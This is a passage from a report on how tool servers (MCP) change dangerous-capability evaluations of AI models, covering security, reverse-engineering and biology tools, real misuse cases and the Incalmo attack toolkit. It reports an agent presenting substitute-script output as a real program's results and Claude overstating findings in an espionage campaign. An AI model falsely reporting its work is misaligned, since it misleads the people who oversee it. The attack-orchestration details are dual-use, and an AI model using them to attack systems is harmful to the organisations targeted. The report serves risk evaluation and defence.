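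Another is structured queries. An agent with a text copy of the readable code can search it for a word, but many important questions are about relationships, such as which functions use a piece of data or how the program reaches a certain function. The suite's database already holds the answers. PyGhidra-MCP can also search by meaning, so an agent can look for code that checks passwords even if the word "password" never appears in it.

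Renaming is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent is studying a recipe program and finds a function with the placeholder name "function_217", which multiplies a number by 28.35. The agent works out that the function converts ounces to grams and renames it "ounces_to_grams". The suite now shows the new name wherever the program calls that function. When the agent later reads the code for shopping lists, it can immediately see that the program is converting weights. Each new name makes the next function easier to understand.

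Names and comments also serve as memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a large program far exceeds that limit. Notes in the database remain available after the original code is no longer in the agent's input, and a second agent can use them without repeating the work.

An agent with a shell could in principle do all of this without the server. Ghidra can run without its graphical interface and keeps its projects on disk, and a capable coding model could write scripts to query it and change names. The server saves the agent from writing and correcting those scripts. PyGhidra-MCP's search by meaning would take longer to reproduce, because the agent would have to build the index itself.

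Most of these tools supply convenience and memory rather than expert judgement, so they don't fit neatly into the categories of thin and thick wrappers. The 70-tool server comes closest to a thick wrapper, because about a dozen of its tools look for features an analyst would want to find, such as hidden text, encryption, defences against analysis, or one common type of programming error. The project's overview does not give the accuracy of these detectors. If they often miss things or raise false alarms, they could mislead a model that relies on them.

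A longer list of tools can also be a drawback, because every description takes up part of the model's input. PyGhidra-MCP's developers keep their tool list narrow and the descriptions short for this reason. They also warn that the server can start answering requests before its search index is ready. An evaluator who starts a timed test too early could therefore give the model a partly working tool and record a score that is too low.

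### What each server adds to a shell

| Server | Installation | State kept between calls | Expertise supplied | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-kali-server | One Kali package, plus the security programs | None, according to puffert | None | Demonstration of a scan |
| puffert's Kali server | Manual, plus the security programs | Machines, passwords and findings | Written procedure and tidier output | Tests of the code |
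| MetasploitMCP | One Kali package, plus Metasploit | Open connections, which Metasploit manages | None beyond Metasploit's library | Feature list |
| HexStrike AI | One Kali package, plus many security programs | Stored results and running jobs | Components that choose programs and settings | Success rates without a method |
| PentestMCP | Source code, plus the programs it operates | Open connections, which Metasploit manages | Very little | Four models on two machines |
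| PentestChain | Container with the main programs | Scan results in a database | Table of exploits and a ten-phase procedure | Timed runs on older systems |
| Ghidra servers | Ghidra, plus a server | Full analysis, names and comments | Little, except in the 70-tool server | Feature lists and tests of the code |
| angr's server | A few extra packages | Full analysis, names and comments | None beyond angr's own analysis | Feature list |

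Installation still takes some effort. A package manager fetches the server in about a minute, but most of the effort goes into installing the programs it runs and connecting it to a model. That effort matters in an argument about technical non-experts, the threat actor in the template by Goemans and colleagues, but hardly matters for an apprentice, who would probably have Kali already.

The two families also keep different kinds of state. The penetration-testing servers mainly store a record of progress, such as which machines the agent has found and which connections are open. An agent can copy most of that into a text file. The reverse-engineering servers store an analysed version of the program, which improves as the agent works and is harder to replace with notes.

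There is only weak evidence that either kind of server improves a model's performance. PentestMCP and PentestChain have measured results, but neither set isolates the server's contribution. Ezetta and Feng made no runs without their PentestMCP servers, and the evaluation plan in *PentestChain* compares the system with two other attack frameworks. For the reverse-engineering servers, the developers' documentation describes features and, in some cases, tests that check whether the software runs correctly. Those tests do not measure whether a model understands a program better or finds more weaknesses with the server.

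Testers therefore have to decide what to include before they know how much it helps. For HexStrike AI and PentestChain, the only reliable way to find out is to run the model with and without the toolkit. A reverse-engineering server is worth including whenever the test involves compiled programs. It is free and easy to copy into an offline environment, and evaluators can finish the slow analysis before the model's time starts.

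## Servers for biological and chemical databases

Most of the security servers run programs on the user's machine. Scientific servers more often connect a model to databases that universities, public institutes and companies host elsewhere. Many of these databases are free and have interfaces for ordinary software, so an agent with a shell and an internet connection can query them without MCP. In an offline test environment, an agent can query only the data that testers have copied in advance.

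Combining several databases is awkward, though. *MCPmed*, an article that calls for more MCP servers in bioinformatics, says that services differ in how they accept requests, identify users and split long results into pages. A coding agent can often write code to handle these differences. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says such agents make computational biology more accessible.

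### Who builds the scientific servers

BioMCP, from the company GenomOncology, began as a thin wrapper. Playbooks' *BioMCP (Biomedical Database Integration) MCP server* page dates the server's release to April 2025 and lists three sources, covering clinical trials, medical papers and genetic variants. The project's documentation, *BioMCP*, now lists 70 sources. BioMCP also works as an ordinary command-line program.

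BioContextAI is a registry of servers built by other people. Malte Kuehl and Victor Puelles of Aarhus University started it with several European research institutes, and *BioContextAI is a community hub for agentic biomedical systems* (Kuehl, Schaub and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to biologists. In November 2025 it listed more than 40 servers with hundreds of tools, according to scverse (2025), a partner project that develops software for analysing cell data. The registry probably lists only a small fraction of the biomedical projects that Chidambaram and colleagues counted on GitHub.

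BioContextAI also has its own server, which connects to databases of proteins, drug targets and clinical trials. In EMBL's *Connecting AI to biology*, Julio Saez-Rodriguez of the European Bioinformatics Institute notes that volunteers, rather than the institutions that run the databases, often write the registry's servers.

Harvard Medical School's ToolUniverse is much larger, with more than 2,700 tools as of July 2026, including databases, statistical software and models that predict a drug's side effects (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, *ToolUniverse*, 2025). With so many tools, it needs a search function to find the relevant ones. Experts review each tool before Gao and colleagues add it.

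ToolUniverse also has more than 130 "skills", which are close to thick wrappers. In one example, a user asked which genes in airway cells responded to a steroid drug. Without the user writing any code, the skill loaded measurements of 63,677 genes in eight samples, adjusted for differences between the donors, ran a standard statistical test and found 4,028 genes whose activity had changed.

*ChemMCP* (Yu and Sun, 2025) presents a chemistry toolkit from a research group at Ohio State University. In the group's experiments, an agent with chemistry tools did not consistently outperform the same language models without them. Specialised tasks required specialised tools, but the model's own reasoning mattered more on exam-style questions.

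AI companies now supply scientific connectors too. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* announced six in October 2025, including one for the medical literature and one for a company's laboratory records. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on a test of laboratory protocols, above a human baseline of 0.79, but that score describes the model, not the connectors. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude Science* describes a newer application with more than 60 built-in biology databases and a connector to ToolUniverse. Users can also add any other MCP server.

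Google and OpenAI package their tools as "skills", which are instructions and scripts for an agent. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a bundle that draws on more than 30 life-science databases and tools, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a plug-in for more than 50. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, to eligible organisations, but anyone can use the plug-in with the company's ordinary models. A developer that tests a model in a plain harness may therefore leave out scientific software that it gives its customers.

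### Following a receptor across databases

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the user asked whether the oxytocin receptor was a realistic drug target and whether existing drugs offered a starting point. The receptor is a protein through which cells respond to the hormone oxytocin, and some researchers suspect that activating it could help autistic people with social communication.

The agent first looked up the identifier of the receptor's gene, ENSG00000180914, and used it to retrieve 393 disease associations and a list of nine drugs. It then searched a chemistry database, where the receptor's identifier is CHEMBL2049, and found measurements of how strongly various compounds bind to the receptor.

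The agent then ran a prediction model on a drug called nolasiban and got a high score for its chance of entering the brain. However, nolasiban blocks the receptor, and the autism hypothesis requires a drug that activates it. The agent concluded that a suitable drug was chemically plausible but that nolasiban was not one.

A model working from memory could easily get one digit of an identifier wrong. The wrong identifier would look genuine but might refer to another gene or to nothing. Long sequences are even harder to recall. The UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2* page reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 10% on sequence questions in a setting where it apparently had to find the sequences without tools.

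Saez-Rodriguez explains that a model's training data in biology is often incomplete or soon out of date, whereas a server can query the current database. He expects this to reduce invented answers. Even when a server returns a real record, though, the model may have asked for the wrong one or may copy its identifier incorrectly into the answer. The Swarup Lab, a university laboratory, therefore goes too far when it promises "No hallucinated accession numbers" (the identifiers of database records) on its *Model Context Protocol* page.

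### How much the tools help, and with what

Gao and colleagues ran two coding agents, with and without ToolUniverse, on 130 questions from LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Sixty questions were about the contents of biomedical databases, and 70 were about DNA and protein sequences.

| Agent and model | Database questions, without tools | Database questions, with tools | Sequence questions, without tools | Sequence questions, with tools |
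|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.7% | 78.3% | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

On the database questions, the tools removed half of Claude Code's errors and more than 60% of Codex's. Claude refused some questions on safety grounds, and Gao and colleagues marked those as wrong, so its scores understate its ability both with and without the tools. With the tools, both agents beat Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research, which scored 74.4% on the database questions and 81.9% on the sequence questions.

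The comparison is flawed because Codex received an instruction about using tools only in the runs with ToolUniverse, and that instruction may account for some of its gain. The database questions also suit the platform unusually well, because the tools can retrieve records that contain the answers. The gain might be much smaller on a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

Another of Gao and colleagues' examples shows why retrieving the right data is not enough. The agent analysed a trial of a tuberculosis vaccine in health workers and found that vaccination was associated with more severe adverse events (health problems recorded during the trial). But the tool included only the 791 people who had at least one adverse event. If the vaccine gave mild reactions to people who would otherwise have had none, this exclusion could distort the comparison. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that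 a researcher still has to judge whether the group and the measure suit the question.

OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro tests this kind of judgement with 129 problems in computational biology, in which one plausible but wrong choice can spoil every later step. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 28.7% of them at its highest reasoning setting. Models often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to apply the right fix, a weakness that connecting them to another database would not address.

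### Biological tests that supply specialist software

An early example is OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code. The system card includes tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The agent almost always got a perfect score when designing DNA fragments for a common assembly technique. It did much worse when generating protein sequences with a specialised design program. It could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results.

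That failure is weak evidence about the agent's biological ability, because the agent never ran the program. A server with the program already running would have removed the obstacle. The agent might still have failed, but for a reason more relevant to the test. The false report is also a reason for evaluators to check the record of tool calls rather than rely on the agent's account.

SecureBio had a second problem with the harness. During testing, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began to answer after one reasoning step of about 15 seconds. It scored lower than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the affected questions.

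OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards to the agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did not use these tests to claim that the agent was incapable.

SecureBio later published a fuller test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to design DNA fragments, program a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid, and complete a dual-use task about a safeguard on DNA orders. The models had a shell and a programming library for biology in every task, plus web search and the manufacturer's simulator in the robot task.

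Each model had ten runs at each task. Biologists with a PhD or similar experience had up to five hours per task, without AI help, and averaged 33% on the fragments task, 20% on the robot task and 22% on the dual-use task. The models that attempted the tasks beat the median expert on all three. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the fragments task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on the robot task. The models did worst on the dual-use task, which has no published procedure.

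These results don't mean that the models are better biologists than the experts. Only 9 to 13 people completed each task, and some of their errors were in programming, not biology. The models' scores also exclude refusals, so a few are based on very little data. Three of the models refused the dual-use task every time, so the test didn't measure whether they could do it.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested seven models on an earlier stage, in which the agent has to find suitable software and get it working. Many scored near 80% when choosing a program for a stated function, but every model did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents then had to navigate a program's code and carry out basic operations with it. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and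 adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help.

Lee and colleagues often attribute the failures to mishandled data and to errors in running the software unattended, which have little to do with biology. *Five Things* gives the example of Grok, which did not realise that the user would accept an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. A well-designed tool server prevents many such mistakes, so agents with one would probably have scored higher. It would help less with choosing a program for a realistic project, unless it was a thick wrapper with that choice built in.

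Stronger models may be able to rebuild some tools that no server provides. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. It also outperformed every other tested model on the parts of a protein-design workflow that it was willing to attempt. A year earlier, agents could use protein-design software but did so inconsistently, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. An agent that can rebuild a tool depends less on finding a server for it, although rebuilding takes time and computing resources.

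None of these results isolates the effect of the specialist software. Liu and colleagues compared models with one another and with experts, and Lee and colleagues varied the instructions. OpenAI compared some models with and without web browsing, and saw some gain on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. SecureBio reported GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on three knowledge tests without Codex, its usual harness. On the test that covers the rarest specialist knowledge, the model scored about 68%, and the harness appears to have made no difference. But Codex is a general coding agent, so this comparison does not show what biological software adds.

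Gao and colleagues' experiment is the closest substitute, but it used ordinary research questions. Repeating it for dangerous capabilities would require tasks that models do not already solve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still distinguish between models.

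Evaluators would not need to repeat the experiment for every scientific server. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that biological tools differ in risk, and it concentrates on those that contribute materially to design or experiment planning. A server that only retrieves published records would usually be a lower priority.

### Why laboratory work limits these tests

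A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so an agent with the right tools could in principle carry out every step. Biological and chemical work also requires someone to handle physical materials, notice when an experiment is going wrong and work out why. Part of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and rarely write down, so a database server cannot retrieve it.

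In 2025, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours testing a version of ChatGPT agent for OpenAI that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The agent also gave some wrong details that could have led even semi-experienced people to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

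Liu and colleagues tested one of their tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code for a robot to join pieces of DNA, using a commercial kit and the supplier's instructions. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the equipment, told it where the materials were and passed on any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated task. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas the assistant in the laboratory kept returning errors until the code ran. If so, testers who supply a tool may also need a harness that makes the agent use it. The experiment covered one routine, well-documented procedure with a person on hand, so it is weak evidence that a model could guide a novice through a long project.

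Better design software can raise a project's chance of success, but only up to a limit set by the laboratory work. Suppose a school biology club wants to make bacteria that glow. It has a 50% chance of getting the design right and, if it does, a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work, so its overall chance is 5%. Software that raised the chance of a correct design to 90% would raise the overall chance to 9%. The overall chance could not exceed 10% unless the club also got better at the laboratory work.

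A developer could therefore argue that a novice would fail in the laboratory even with the best scientific servers. Computer-based tests cannot support that argument because they do not measure laboratory skill. Supporting it requires evidence from people doing physical work, such as a supervised study in which novices attempt harmless procedures with and without the model. The argument is much weaker for a threat actor who already has laboratory training. Such a person may find the software harder than the laboratory work, so a test that leaves out the available tools could seriously underestimate how much the model helps.

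## An espionage campaign run through tool servers

For cyberattacks, unlike biological weapons, there is public evidence of attackers using tool servers against real victims. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation in which a group used Claude Code with MCP servers to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese state-sponsored. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

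The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believes this is the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

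MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". The entry draws mainly on Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Common tools and custom integration

The group's main tools were standard open-source security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude Code ran on a Kali Linux machine and reached these programs through MCP servers, according to Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later study by Anthropic staff. The November report lists five kinds of server, and most have a close equivalent in an ordinary test harness:

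| What the server did | Nearest equivalent in a test |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on penetration-testing machines | Shell access |
| Controlled a web browser | A browser |
| Analysed code for security problems | Shell access with analysis programs |
| Ran testing frameworks on suspected weaknesses | Shell access with the same frameworks |
| Received signals that an attack had worked | A second machine on the cyber range |

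A developer that tested the same model with a shell, a browser and the usual programs would therefore have covered nearly everything the servers could do, but not the software that directed the operation, where the group did most of its custom work. This software divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, recorded the state of each attack, decided when to start the next phase and combined the results. The operators had persuaded those instances that the work was legitimate. The software did much of the job of a thick wrapper, except that it called the model rather than being called by it.

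Claude also kept structured notes on what it had found and done, so the operators could resume an attack after an interruption or hand it to someone else without reconstructing the history.

Neither account names a public tool server, so the group, which was well resourced and professionally organised, may have written its own. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with downloaded servers, and better evidence that a skilled team can get a lot from a model without writing advanced malware. Anthropic expected the method to spread quickly because it depended so little on private tools.

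### How much the model did by itself

The estimate of 80 to 90% comes from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. No person could have typed them that fast, so software must have been running much of the attack without waiting for instructions. But the number of requests is a poor measure of which actions mattered most, because checking hundreds of services for weaknesses takes hundreds of requests and choosing the right target takes only one decision.

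Anthropic gives two examples of how much time Claude and the operators each spent. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. The human share was at most a seventh of the combined time in each example. These figures exclude the time the group spent building its software.

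People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

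A model that falsely reports success while working alone fails the task, but an operator who can spot the error in ten minutes may still find the model very useful. Tests without a human partner can therefore underestimate how much a model helps a skilled team. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' security skills, interprets the campaign similarly in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, concluding that models could give useful tactical help with the right software and human assistance but were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous campaigns.

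Some outside experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's role. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that the announcement was partly marketing. Anthropic agreed that such attacks still require skilled people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Outsiders could not easily settle this dispute, because the November report does not name the victims or the version of Claude. It also gives no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that other security teams could look for in their records.

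Other critics questioned whether the campaign was new. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as writing that "the threat actors aren't inventing something new here." This matters less for an inability claim than it might seem, since a familiar attack on a government agency is still harmful. The same sceptics raised a more serious objection, that AI agents do not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. If that is right, the group might have achieved similar results without Claude, and the model's uplift would be small. Anthropic's report does not estimate what the group could have done without it.

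### Risk scores for 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with others who had misused Claude. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to techniques in the MITRE catalogue. They included only accounts with enough detail to do this, so the sample may not represent misuse in general.

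Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100, although its range of techniques was not exceptional. It used 30 techniques across 13 of the catalogue's 14 broad categories. The median was 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors had a profile similar to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

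Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to its scaffolding, which linked the techniques into an operation that Claude could mostly run by itself. This is plausible, but the score cannot confirm it, because a state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would score highly for threat profile and impact whatever scaffolding it used.

The choice of interface did not predict risk. About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, but those who used only the chat application, only coding tools or only the API (the connection through which other software calls the model) had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Tools may still make a difference, because the study compared ways of reaching Claude, not accounts with and without tool servers. A Claude Code user might have had a whole Kali machine attached or no security tools at all. The similar risk among chat-only users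 is still a reason for developers to test models in a chat window as well as in an agent.

The type of work was a better guide to risk. The 54 actors who used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. More actors did this kind of hands-on work in the second half of the study, and the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. If the pattern holds, isolated capture-the-flag challenges miss some of the most important work, and a cyber range with several connected machines is a better test.

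### The dispute over the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and reports its test results. Anthropic published the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* about six weeks before the report on GTG-1002. The card said that red teamers, who try to make a model do harmful things, considered Sonnet 4.5 "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

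After the November report, baybar argued in a thread on the forum LessWrong (*baybar's Shortform*) that the campaign showed this assessment to be wrong. But the campaign can't directly contradict the assessment, because the attackers must have been using an earlier model when they were caught. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September.

baybar knew this and thought it made matters worse. If an older model, presumably Claude Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, could do most of the work in such a campaign, then Sonnet 4.5 could probably do at least as much. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) supports the second step, since it reports that Sonnet 4.5 matched or outperformed Opus 4.1 at finding weaknesses in code and at other cyber skills. The argument is strong but indirect, because nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have performed in the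 attackers' software.

Whether the campaign was "mostly-autonomous" depends on whether the term refers to the share of actions the model took or to running without human decisions. Claude took 80 to 90% of the tactical actions, but people still approved the main steps. Someone who replied to baybar agreed that the system card undersold the model's abilities, and guessed that Anthropic already knew about the campaign when it published the card and did not count it as mostly autonomous. The timing fits, since a ten-day investigation that began in mid-September would have ended a few days before the release. However, the November report describes the model's operations as "largely autonomous", which seems to mean much the same thing.

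Another reply accepted that Sonnet 4.5 might be incapable of advanced operations but argued that this offered little protection, because GTG-1002 used common programs that are not hard to run, and simple operations can do plenty of harm. This is the more important criticism, because it would apply even if the system card were entirely accurate. Testers can choose tasks that are too difficult, and a model that fails them may still manage the simple attacks that work on poorly protected organisations. Goemans and colleagues advise examining the easiest harmful scenarios first to prevent this mistake.

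Developers still need to measure uplift despite this criticism, because attackers could run simple scans long before they had language models. A developer could still argue that its model adds little to such attacks, but it would need to compare people working with and without the model, because a low score on difficult challenges would not be enough.

The attackers' harness might also explain why the red teamers' judgement did not match the campaign. It is unclear from the disputed sentence what tools or software the red teamers used. If they had no system for directing many instances of Claude over several days, they may not have seen everything the model could do. To find out, someone would have to run the same model in both harnesses.

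The "advanced" part of the assessment would soon have needed revising anyway. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, the leading models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data, and changes to the scaffolding and tools. In 2026, Google identified for the first time an attacker that it believed had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about. Evaluators who correctly find that a model can't do something may therefore learn little about models released a few months later.

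### Other attackers with tool servers

Several reports describe misuse of HexStrike AI, the public toolkit that combines many security programs with components that choose among them. In September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* warned that attackers were discussing it on the dark web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* reported that they wanted to use it against three newly disclosed weaknesses in Citrix network products.

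This is fairly weak evidence of successful use. Much of it is attackers' own claims about how much time the toolkit saved, which may be boasts. Check Point Research also says the discussions took place within hours of HexStrike's release, but the project had been on GitHub since July, well before the Citrix weaknesses became public. The warning may refer to a later version.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT31, a group with links to the Chinese government, told Gemini it was trying out HexStrike's MCP tools and asked for help with tests against specific targets in the United States. The claim about HexStrike was part of a cover story, so it does not prove that the group ran the toolkit.

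The same report gives a clearer example: Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers advertised it as a custom-built AI for attackers. Google found that it actually ran on commercial models, including Gemini, and used MCP servers to connect them with open-source products such as HexStrike. This matters for arguments about non-experts because installing HexStrike and its many programs takes some skill, and a paying customer can leave that work to the seller. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed attackers gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

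AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives a better idea of what a less skilled attacker can achieve. It describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low-to-medium technical ability. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, without exploiting flaws in the firewalls' software. In several organisations, the attacker then took over the system that manages staff accounts.

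Anything more difficult usually failed. The attacker could not fix broken attack code or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan, and moved on from well-defended targets. AWS concludes that AI gave the attacker efficiency and scale but not deeper skill.

AWS does not mention tool servers, but Assured (2026), a security publication, reports that the same attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025. Within eight weeks, the attacker had replaced it with a custom MCP server called ARXON. This server sent information about victims' networks to models such as DeepSeek and Claude, which returned attack plans. A test harness based on the attacker's December tools would have been out of date by February. The case also supports the forum argument that simple operations can do harm, although neither account measures how many firewalls the attacker could have entered with ordinary scanning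 programs and no AI.

AWS learned much of this because the attacker had left the operation's files on a publicly accessible server. In another case, an autonomous attack agent accidentally exposed its own files, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used them to show that the agent relied mainly on a DeepSeek model for its reasoning during attacks. Both investigations are useful because they do not depend on an AI company's account of how people misused its product.

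Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker the company investigated was using an approach similar to GTG-1002's. It names PentAGI, a public framework that anyone can download and that reproduces much of the software GTG-1002 had to build a year earlier to direct the model. A lone French-speaking activist who used such frameworks gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. The activist also built several custom tools with Claude's help, so this access cannot be attributed to the frameworks alone.

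The report also confirms that attackers use the reverse-engineering and database servers that a plain harness may lack. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, connected Claude to a reverse-engineering program through a tool server. Claude made thousands of requests to the program while looking for weaknesses in network equipment, then wrote attack code and tested it on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown weaknesses in a month. Another server connected the model to a search engine for internet-facing systems. Evaluators would find that server harder to reproduce in an offline test. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company.

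Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's report, unlike similar ones from OpenAI, includes technical indicators that other security teams can use. However, the report gives no overall figures for misuse, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, so the report cannot show how common such attacks are. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the most automated attacks were not always the worst.

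## An attack toolkit tested on weaker and stronger models

Researchers can measure how much tools contribute to an attack by running the same model with different tools on a cyber range. Investigators cannot rerun a real attack this way, so they can rarely tell how much the tools helped. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had only a shell with models that also had Incalmo, a purpose-built attack toolkit. Lucas works at Anthropic and the other five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

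Models use Incalmo by writing short Python programs that call its functions; it is not one of the public MCP servers. The experiment therefore shows what a thick wrapper can do for a model, however the two are connected, but it doesn't test the servers people download. Singer and colleagues have made the code public, and turning it into a tool server would probably take little work.

The paper's numbers depend on the version. An early version, which Anthropic summarised in June 2025, tested six models on ten simulated networks. A revision tested nine models on the same ten networks. A later revision, which cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, expanded the benchmark to 40 networks and added Claude Sonnet 4.

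### How Incalmo divides the work

The ten original networks had 25 to 50 machines each. One copied the layout, software and weaknesses of Equifax's network at the time of its data breach, and the attacker had to take data from 48 databases. Another was based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the attacker had to reach 15 pieces of critical equipment. The others used layouts that are common in companies or in earlier research. Singer and colleagues counted 125 to 246 separate stages in the attack on each network, such as gaining access to a particular machine, compared with fewer than ten in the challenges used to test an earlier system, PentestGPT.

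A model with only a shell has to plan such an attack and also write every command correctly. Incalmo is a thick wrapper that separates these jobs. The model chooses from five broad actions, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it, and names the machines involved. The toolkit then selects and configures the programs, runs them and returns an organised result. In the main experiments, ordinary code did this work without a second language model. The model can request access to a machine without knowing its weaknesses, because the code looks for a known weakness and a matching exploit.

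Incalmo also keeps a database of the machines, weaknesses and passwords found so far and a map of possible routes through the network, both of which the model can query. Without them, everything the model learns stays in its input. In one shell-only run in the later revision, Claude Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). A single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this clutter makes it harder for a model to follow a plan.

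### Results with and without the toolkit

Singer and colleagues gave each model five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network and counted the best one. In the six-model version, on five of the ten networks at least one model with Incalmo reached every goal, and on four more at least one reached some of the goals. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack, and the best result was Claude Sonnet 3.5 taking one of the 25 files on one network.

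The nine-model revision has the same totals for models with Incalmo but a better result for the shell. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking took 11 of the 25 files on the same network with a short prompt that Singer and colleagues had written with an expert at an AI company. The same model took none with a longer prompt from an established benchmark. The tools were identical, so the prompt alone seems to have made the difference. Two teams that both report a test "with shell access" may therefore have used quite different harnesses.

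Counting the stages a model reached gives a finer measure than counting stolen files. In the nine-model revision, the best runs with Incalmo covered between 48% and 100% of the stages, depending on the network, and the best runs without it covered between 1% and 30%. On the Equifax simulation, four models reached more than 99% of the stages with Incalmo and 0.8% without it.

The toolkit also mattered more than the size of the model. With Incalmo, small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini reached every goal on five of the networks, while larger models without it didn't fully succeed on any.

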